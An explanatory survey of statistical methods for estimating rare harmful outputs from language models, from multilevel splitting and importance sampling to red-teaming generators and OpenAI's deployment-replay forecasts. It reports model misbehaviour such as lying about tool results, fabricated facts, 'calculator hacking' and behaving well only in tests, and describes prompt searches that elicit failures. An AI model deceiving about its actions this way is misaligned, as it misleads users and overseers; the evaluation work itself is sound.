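Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard form, for a score $s$, a target threshold $\tau$ and rising levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=\tau$:

$$\Pr(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

The method could split a probability of 1 in 10,000 into four steps of 1 in 10. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the typical error would be about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 samples to match that. In practice the samples aren't independent, because the method fills each new level by copying and altering the few samples that reached it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs of prompts and answers, so its estimate accounts for randomness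 in both the prompt and the answer.

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial answers side by side, and every few tokens it copies those that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others. These are hard to recognise early, because a harmful answer may look harmless for its first few words. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses this with "twist" functions, which use the eventual outcome to guide the choice of partial answers. In August 2026, Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng proposed an adaptive multilevel version of this method for estimating rare events.

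The same four researchers and Gustavo Didier then developed a method that needs no extra training (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At regular intervals, it sorts partial answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies. It first groups them by the model's internal activity, which may show signs of a harmful ending before the text does, and later in the answer by the harm score.

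Weights keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and only two are in a promising group. If the method replaces those two with 500 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.000004, so the group's total weight stays at 0.002. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the finished answers that are harmful.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the method of Angell and colleagues. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on three categories of StrongREJECT request, with 1,024 samples per run. The errors are for the average of five runs, measured against the rate in 10,000 direct samples.

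| Category | Rate in direct samples | Error, twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 54% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 129% | 26% |

Weighted Ensemble did best in all three categories, but these harms were too common to need a special method. Averaging five runs of 1,024 direct samples would have given typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, which are similar to or lower than Weighted Ensemble's.

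The comparison may also be unfair to Angell and colleagues' method, which relies on the less safe variant giving harmful answers much more often than the target does. In this test, 2.3% of the variant's answers to the disinformation requests were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target's. For hate and harassment, the figure was 1.9%, half the target's rate. We therefore can't infer much from the large errors about how the method performs with a suitable variant.

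Liu and colleagues also tested a much rarer event, in which a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method typically varied between runs by three times the true value. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have varied by 2.4 times the true value, and the best version of Weighted Ensemble varied by 1.6 times. By this measure, Weighted Ensemble was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples, and Angell and colleagues' method, which uses a less safe variant of the model, was slightly less precise than direct sampling.

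However, direct sampling would have returned zero in 84% of runs, while the less safe variant returned zero in 11%. The variant's estimates vary widely, as they would if a few samples had very heavy weights, with most estimates too low and an occasional one far too high. A tester would still prefer the variant for finding out whether a prompt can cause harm, but would have to average many runs to get the actual probability.

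Methods that aim their samples at one kind of failure have a further problem when the definition of harm changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. Estimates from the less safe variant and from twisted sequential Monte Carlo were then about 60% too low. The samples from these two methods included few of the milder stories that now counted as toxic. Weighted Ensemble draws every token from the target model, and its errors stayed below 15%.

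### From single prompts to many

Single-prompt estimates that take little compute let a tester measure how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues applied theirs to the 7,725 rewrites by Grok-3 described earlier. The rewrites kept the meaning and contained no deliberate jailbreaks, but the probability of harm often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite.

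The estimate for the original wording is too small to check by direct sampling and could be far too low, but the general pattern doesn't depend on it. The team took 100 requests and sampled 100 answers directly from each of three target models. With the original wording, 5% to 17% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, depending on the model. With the rewrite that had the highest estimate, 31% to 64% did.

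Because of this sensitivity, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the request. A tester needs estimates for many wordings, which together approximate the distribution of elicitation probabilities over prompts. Angell and colleagues used estimates this way when they forecast from 30% of the rewrites to the other 70%. Scoring 1,000 prompts takes 500,000 answers at 500 samples per prompt, or 10 million at 10,000 samples per prompt.

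Errors in the estimates for the highest-ranked prompts affect the forecast most. One answer with a huge weight can make an ordinary prompt look like the worst in the set. A tester can reduce this problem by using one set of answers to choose the worst prompts, then measuring those prompts again with fresh answers before fitting a line.

The random split made the forecast much easier than a real one, because almost every request had rewrites on both sides. A harder test would put all the rewrites of a request on the same side. This test would still leave out new subjects, jailbreaks, long conversations and the harmless prompts that make up most ordinary use.

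Angell and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by simulating ordinary users. A simulator would write the user's messages, and the less safe variant would write the replies. The weight would be the product of the ratios for all the replies. The user's messages need no ratio, because the same simulator writes them whichever model replies. The weights therefore correct for replacing the target with a less safe variant, but not for any difference between the simulator and real users.

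## Directing the generator towards failures and correcting for it

Testers can also apply importance sampling to prompts by searching for ones that make the target model fail and sampling mostly from those. Engineers tried the same method on self-driving cars, using a learned model of traffic as the original distribution, several years before Wu and Hilton tried it on language models.

### Crash rates in learned traffic

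*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) estimated how often a self-driving car would come dangerously close to a collision on a highway. Serious accidents are so rare that proving a car safe on real roads could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The researchers therefore simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, where the car under test drove among five other vehicles.

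To make the other vehicles drive like people, the team trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in NGSim, a public set of highway recordings from the US Department of Transportation. A second network learned to tell the imitations from the recordings, and the team rewarded the imitators more when the two were harder to tell apart. The team trained several imitators and measured how the values in their final layers varied. They then drew a new set of values for each simulation, so the driving style changed from run to run.

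They scored each run by its shortest time to collision, meaning how soon two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as they were. A run counted as dangerous if this time fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. For one of the two driving systems they tested, about 1 run in 80,000 fell below that threshold.

To find dangerous runs faster, they used the cross-entropy method, which repeats four steps:

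1. Simulate a few thousand runs from the current distribution of starting positions, speeds and driving styles.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%.
3. Weight each of these by how likely it was under the original traffic model compared with the current distribution.
4. Shift the current distribution towards the weighted average of these runs.

Suppose the vehicle behind the car starts at an average of 15 metres per second, and the weighted average in the most dangerous runs is 17. The team's setting moves the distribution 80% of the way towards those runs, so the next round would use an average of about 16.6. The weights in step 3 keep the search close to dangerous situations that are fairly likely under the traffic model. In the team's experiments, the search learned to box the car in and to make the vehicles behind it about 20% faster.

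The team then simulated new runs from the final distribution and weighted the dangerous ones to estimate how often they would occur under the original traffic model. They also limited how far the search could move from that model, both to keep the driving realistic and to avoid extreme weights, which would have made the estimate unstable.

#### How much the search saved

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling. The search saves less computation than this ratio suggests, because the weights add some variation to the estimate and the search itself uses simulations.

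For the first driving system, which used laser sensors, 100,000 runs from the final distribution gave a rate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with 14.1 for the same number of direct runs. But the search had already used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for direct sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of the weighted estimate.

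The second system also used camera images, which made each simulation about 15 times slower. The team reused the search settings from the first system and needed only 20,000 runs for the search. The weighted estimate from 50,000 further runs had a standard error of 1.8 per 100,000. Direct sampling with all 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 3.9 per 100,000, so in this case the search reduced the error even after counting the runs it used.

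The weighted estimates were less reliable for milder events. In the first system, the search targeted times to collision below 0.14 seconds. For a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate was 108 per 100,000, while 1.3 million direct runs gave 133. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it, but we would also expect an underestimate if the search had moved away from milder near-misses. Liu and colleagues saw a much larger error of this kind when they changed the toxicity threshold after sampling.

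#### Whose crash rate it is

Even a perfect weighted estimate gives only the crash rate in the traffic model, which could differ from the real rate. O'Kelly and colleagues state that the rate is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated. They learned driving styles from recordings, but chose the ranges of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves. The recordings show people reacting to other human drivers, and people may behave differently around a self-driving car.

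If real drivers make sharp cut-ins more often than the imitators do, the estimated crash rate will be too low, however well the weighting works. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method is still useful for finding dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate.

They left methods that handle many variables better to later work. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) addressed this with deep importance sampling, in which a neural network helps choose the test scenarios. Better sampling can reduce the error in the estimated rate for a given traffic model, but it can't correct errors in the model itself.

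### Small language models with a known mix of prompts

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, removed this source of error by defining their own prompt distributions. Each prompt was 21 to 34 tokens long, and most of the tokens were drawn independently with fixed probabilities. One of the eight distributions produced random English words, and another produced random pieces of Python code. Because Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of every prompt, any error in the final rate had to come from the estimation method.

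The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its next word, a harmless stand-in for harmful behaviour. The paper suggests that the grader could instead be a "catastrophe detector" that recognises actions likely to cause large-scale harm.

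To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each mix. They selected up to 256 target tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

#### Searching for prompts

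Two of their methods search for prompts that trigger the target token. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

Here $p_i(x_i)$ is the original probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$. The score $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much that token raises the target's logit, averaged over the rest of the prompt, and $T$ sets how strongly a high score increases a token's probability. With $T=1$, a token that raises the logit by 3 becomes about 20 times more common relative to a token with no effect.

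ITGIS treats each position separately, so it misses combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token will have a high score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring the whole prompt:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit after prompt $x$. MHIS samples from this distribution in much the same way as Dorman and colleagues' method does for answers, but it revises a prompt by proposing one new token at a time. It adapts its proposals from a well-known algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

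#### Extrapolating from internal activity

Both methods return zero if they never find a prompt that triggers the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) avoids this by recording the model's internal activity just before the output for about 65,000 random prompts. It splits each record into a first part, which lies along the direction that most readily produces the target token, and a second part, which is everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and calculates the share that would produce the token.

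Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in 1 prompt in 10,000. Among 65,000 records, about 6.5 will have an unusual first part and 6.5 an unusual second part, but probably none will have both. The artificial records will include about 43 with both, giving an estimate of 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be unusual together.

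Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of this approach with a model that computes the hash function SHA-256. The function is designed to make finding an input that gives a particular output practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

In the experiments, however, the search methods were more accurate. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. On the four-layer model, estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5 with MHIS, 7 with ITGIS and 9 with QLD. Always guessing the same well-chosen number would typically have been off by a factor of 14.

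#### What the 2026 re-evaluation changed

Wu and Hilton calculated these errors after an adjustment that a real tester couldn't make. They fitted a curve, $ax^c+b$, to bring each method's estimates as close as possible to the true probabilities. They tested the curve on tokens left out of the fit, but fitting it still required the true probabilities of the other tokens. The curve replaced every estimate of zero with a sensible positive number and removed any consistent over- or underestimation.

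Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu dropped this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results, and added a method of their own. Their new scoring rule gives an estimate of zero a finite penalty and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

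The table compares the two evaluations for the four-layer model. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Typical error after Wu and Hilton's adjustment | 2026 loss, equal penalties | 2026 loss, heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 5-fold | 380 | 280,000 |
| ITGIS | 7-fold | 707 | 540,000 |
| QLD | 9-fold | 47 | 860 |
| Parulekar and Liu's method | Not tested | 28 | 4,500 |

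The search methods went from best to worst, mainly because they often returned zero. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, an estimate ten times too high or too low receives a penalty of about 3 points, while an estimate of zero receives about 330 when the true rate is 1 in 10 million.

The size of that penalty depends on a constant in the scoring rule. Making the constant 100 times larger would reduce the penalty from about 330 points to 30. When Parulekar and Liu varied the constant, the order of the two best methods hardly changed, but the losses of the search methods fell steeply as it grew. The table's figures for how much worse the search methods are therefore look more precise than they are.

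In both evaluations, a search that finds triggering prompts can give a good estimate, but one that finds none gives no estimate. A tester who gets a zero knows only that the search failed, and has to choose a number some other way. In their adjustment, Wu and Hilton used the true answers to help choose that number.

#### A search through internal activity

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. It starts with records of this activity on 2,000 ordinary prompts and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these, makes small random changes, and again keeps the closest 40%. Estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Because the method changes numbers instead of words, it can move gradually towards the target, so it estimates a rate of zero less often than a prompt search does.

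The weak point of the search is that it needs a statistical model of ordinary activity to judge which changes are plausible. On prompts made of random hexadecimal characters, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the model was a bell curve. With the heavier-tailed curve that the team chose as its default, 8% were that low. The test covered only 12 tokens, but it suggests that the choice of tail matters as much here as in the Gumbel-tail method. The search may also count patterns of activity that no prompt could produce.

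When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and was about level with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized more, because its estimates tended to be too high. That tendency might suit a developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger. QLD is also much faster, taking just over a second per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with nearly seven minutes for the new method.

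Even the better scores reflect large errors. A single estimate about 250 times too high would receive a loss of 28, although a few very bad estimates may account for much of the average. The true rates are also uncertain. An event with a rate of 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the measured rate has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, their method no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties.

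These experiments used short prompts with exactly known probabilities, small models, and single-token events. Wu and Hilton suggest making the prompts more realistic by drawing them from another generative model. A language model would work because a tester can compute its probability of writing any given prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The estimated failure rate would apply to prompts from that generator.

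### Training a generator to elicit a behaviour

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains generators to find prompts that cause rare behaviours. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for success, to produce realistic prompts in ordinary language. The targets included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run. In an example from Transluce's announcement, shared by Chowdhury (2025), Qwen 2.5 14B seemed to recommend cutting off a finger to fix writer's block.

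A realistic prompt is one that a person could plausibly write, but the generator's success rate doesn't measure how often people actually write it.

#### Why the success rate is not a deployment rate

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of prompts from the trained generator, $P$ the deployment distribution, and $p(x)$ the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. The generator's success rate and the deployment rate are

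$$H=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim\pi}[p(x)],\qquad R=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim P}[p(x)]=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\,p(x)\right].$$

The last step requires $\pi$ to give nonzero probability to every prompt that can cause the behaviour in deployment. Training raises $H$ by changing $\pi$, but $R$ stays the same because users still send the same prompts.

Suppose one prompt in a million causes the behaviour half the time, and no other prompt ever does. The deployment rate is then 1 in 2 million. A generator that learns to write only that prompt will succeed 50% of the time. A less effectively trained generator might succeed 5% of the time, even with the same target model and the same users. The success rate therefore depends on how well the generator was trained as well as on how vulnerable the target model is.

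To convert one rate into the other, the tester needs the ratio $P(x)/\pi(x)$ for each prompt. The tester can compute $\pi(x)$, but nobody has a formula for $P(x)$, the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. Even in billions of stored conversations, most long prompts would appear only once or not at all.

A tester could instead correct back to the generator as it was before training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $Q_0$ is the original generator, $r(x)$ is the reward and $T$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained generator is

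$$\pi(x)\propto Q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/T}.$$

This has the same form as the distribution that MHIS samples from, with the reward in place of the logit. The tester can compute both $Q_0(x)$ and $\pi(x)$, so weighting the samples by $Q_0(x)/\pi(x)$ would give the failure rate for prompts from the original generator. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method for finding failures can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute these ratios. The remaining error would come from differences between the original generator's prompts and those of real users.

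#### What the lower bound establishes

When a behaviour is very rare, a small sample of answers to almost any prompt contains no examples of it, so the generator gets no signal about which prompts are better. Transluce also introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) to solve this problem. PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers match a description of the behaviour. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes sampling answers from a separate model that shows the behaviour more readily, which gives a smoother reward.

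Chowdhury calls PRBO a variational lower bound. The standard way to derive a bound of this type starts with a separate model $q$ that writes only answers showing the behaviour. The target's probability of giving any of those answers can't exceed its total probability of showing the behaviour, so

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\log \mathrm{E}_{o\sim q}\!\left[\frac{M(o\mid x)}{q(o\mid x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathrm{E}_{o\sim q}\big[\log M(o\mid x)-\log q(o\mid x)\big].$$

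The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The tester estimates the bound on the right-hand side by sampling answers from $q$ and computing their probabilities under both models.

For example, suppose the target has two answers that show the behaviour, with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, so $p(x)=0.0001$. If $q$ writes each answer half the time, the bound is 0.00008. If $q$ writes only the rarer one, the bound is 0.00002. Both bounds are valid, but the first is more informative.

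When $q$ misses some of the harmful answers, the lower bound gets looser but remains valid, which makes it safer than an ordinary weighted estimate. The bound still depends on the grader being right, and an estimate of it from a few samples can be too high by chance.

The bound applies to the prompts that the tester examined. It can show that a particular realistic prompt causes the behaviour at least 1% of the time, which is enough to prove that the model has a fault. Averaging the bound over prompts can give a minimum for the generator's success rate. To get a minimum for the deployment rate, the tester also needs to know how often users send such prompts. If at least one in a million user prompts causes the behaviour at least 1% of the time, the deployment rate is at least 1 in 100 million.

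Finding prompts that cause failures doesn't put an upper bound on the deployment rate, however many are found, because the generator may have missed others. A search that finds none doesn't give an upper bound either, because the generator may have been poorly trained, or the reward may have led it towards one kind of prompt and away from another.

#### Categories instead of single prompts

Searching for kinds of prompt is one way to make the missing fact easier to obtain. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user query that lead a model to break the rules for its character. It looks for categories general enough to appear in real use but specific enough to trigger the violations reliably.

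A developer can measure how often real prompts fall into a category even if no prompt in it ever repeats, so the developer doesn't need the probability of any single prompt. If 1 in 20,000 real prompts belongs to a category, and the model breaks its rules on 30% of the prompts in that category, the category adds 1.5 violations per 100,000 prompts to the overall rate. The 30% should be measured on real prompts, however, because a generator may write unusually provocative examples. The total is again a minimum, since it leaves out any category that the search missed.

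### Failures that the search never proposes

Like importance sampling, all of these corrections require the tester to know the probability of each input, or each category, under both distributions, and their estimates leave out any failure that the search can't reach. If half of all failures come from jailbreaks in a language that the generator never uses, the estimate will converge to half the true rate, however many prompts the tester samples.

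A tester can limit the possible rate of failures that the search missed by mixing in ordinary prompts. Suppose 90,000 test prompts come from the search and 10,000 come unchanged from the original mix. If none of the 10,000 ordinary prompts produces a kind of failure that the search missed, the rule of three limits the combined rate of all such failures to about 3 in 10,000.

The search can measure a known kind of failure down to a rate of 1 in a billion, but it doesn't lower the limit on unknown kinds, which is the same as if the tester had run only the 10,000 ordinary prompts. A tester who reports 1 in a billion as the total failure rate is assuming that the search found every important kind of failure.

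Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for models that might behave well in tests and badly only after release. The tester would use an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything that could arrive in deployment. If the wide distribution $Q$ gives every prompt at least $1/c$ of its deployment probability, then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,C(M(x))\;\le\;c\sum_x Q(x)\,C(M(x)),$$

where $C$ is again the grader. The deployment rate is therefore at most $c$ times the rate under $Q$. This is a true upper limit, and the tester doesn't need the exact probability of each prompt in deployment.

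This bound is hard to use when $c$ is large. If $c$ is a million, showing that the deployment rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires showing that the rate under $Q$ is below 1 in 100 billion. For long prompts, $c$ could be far larger. If $Q$ gives each token of a 50-token prompt half its deployment probability, the whole prompt gets less than a quadrillionth of its deployment probability. The estimation method would then have to work at rates far below the 1 in a billion that Wu and Hilton tested, and a prompt search that returned zero would not be enough. The tester would also have to justify the value of $c$, which again requires knowing something about what real users send.

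## Replaying real conversations instead of generating them

A developer whose chatbot is already in use has records of what users send. OpenAI uses such records to test new models, with a method that Williams and colleagues call Deployment Simulation. The prompts come from past conversations instead of a learned generator, and after release the developer can check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real traffic. Forecasts from generated prompts have mostly been checked against more prompts from the same generator, which is a weaker test.

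### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and discard everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, measure how often it occurs in the new answers, and freeze that rate as the forecast.
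5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a tax form. The prefix contains all three messages and GPT-5.2's first two answers. GPT-5.4, the new model, writes the third answer, and the replay ends before the user can react. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

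Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Because the same model graded both the replayed and the real answers, a close match between the two doesn't show that the grades were right.

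The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts and three hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stayed the same as for the previous model.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
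- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the team did not make them entirely before release.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

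A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. For disallowed content, both methods made predictions in 27 cases (nine categories in each of three releases). The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a measured failure rate of zero, so the test could not rank them.

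Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, the model with blind forecasts, and the replay got all four right. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both about as good as guessing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the replay's 92% success rate (12 of 13) after describing all 20 categories, but that figure covers only disallowed content. Across all 20 categories, the replay got 84% of large changes right.

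The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

In the published results for GPT-5.4, the forecasts do little better than assuming that rates haven't changed since GPT-5.2. The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any method that gets the order roughly right will have a high correlation.

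The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
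| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay can detect a real change, since it predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low. A developer comparing that forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected calculator hacking to become less common, but its rate tripled. In all five categories where the forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two, it was too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

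The results did not support the team's first hypothesis. The replay was more accurate than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For a forecast $p$ and $K$ bad answers among $N$, the score was

$$-\frac1N\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where lower is better. This rule gives common behaviours much more weight. The forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low and the one for fabricated facts 2.5 times too low, yet the error on fabricated facts cost about 40 times as much. The test therefore reveals little about accuracy for the rarest categories.

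Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the old rates in 8 of 11 such categories. However, this comparison puts the old rates at a disadvantage because it only includes categories where they were wrong by at least that much. A developer also can't tell which categories these are before release.

The evidence that the forecasts beat Challenging Prompts depends on the version of the analysis. The forecasts registered before release did better on average, but the difference could easily have been chance ($p=0.13$). With the April forecasts, the difference was much clearer ($p=0.006$). After seeing the results, the team found and corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The corrected analysis gave $p=0.047$, which the team says should not count as confirmation.

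The third hypothesis held, because a search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditing system would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. They also found that replaying conversations before GPT-5.1's release would have revealed calculator hacking, which was new at the time. This is one fairly common behaviour, detected in hindsight, so it is limited evidence that the method would catch the next new behaviour.

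### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. To separate these, let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate after $X$ is released. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

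The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The fraction $r(5.4\to5.4)/r(5.4)$ compares the same model's replayed and real answers in the same traffic, so it measures only the error caused by the test environment. The last fraction keeps the model and environment fixed, so it measures only the effect of using older prefixes. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older prefixes raise it by 50%, the forecast will be only 25% too low, because the errors partly cancel.

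The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay ran the model through different software from the real product. They have since fixed this mismatch.

That small prefix error was measured under favourable conditions. The old prefixes were only about six weeks to three and a half months older than the new traffic, and came from the same product. The team also applied the same filters to both, which removed conversations with file attachments, among others. The result doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be if the product gained a major new feature, or for the kinds of use the filters removed.

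Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The team can't attribute all of this variation to users, because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. They had used a long window of past traffic to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent traffic might have been better.

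OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes forecasts by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

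Continuing to check forecasts after release has proved harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts with a warning that some were significantly biased. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's real rates because the simulation had changed too much. A forecast fixed before release is a useful check only if the developer also keeps the measuring system that produced it.

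### What less representative prompts cost

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test the Gumbel-tail method. Volunteers had those conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The team replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. A tester using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more would have been right 63.9% of the time.

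The average combines kinds of task with very different errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. Errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. They put the difference at about 37-fold. They must have calculated this figure differently from their other averages, since the mean error for all misaligned behaviours, most of which are in those six categories, was only a factor of 3.6.

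WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Still, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use. A prompt written before a behaviour existed can still trigger that behaviour if it involves the right kind of task.

The WildChat prompts came from real people, but being two or three years out of date was enough to increase the average error noticeably. A learned generator trained on old conversations would have the same problem, plus any errors of its own in imitating them. A generator trained on recent private traffic might do better than WildChat, but Williams and colleagues did not test one.

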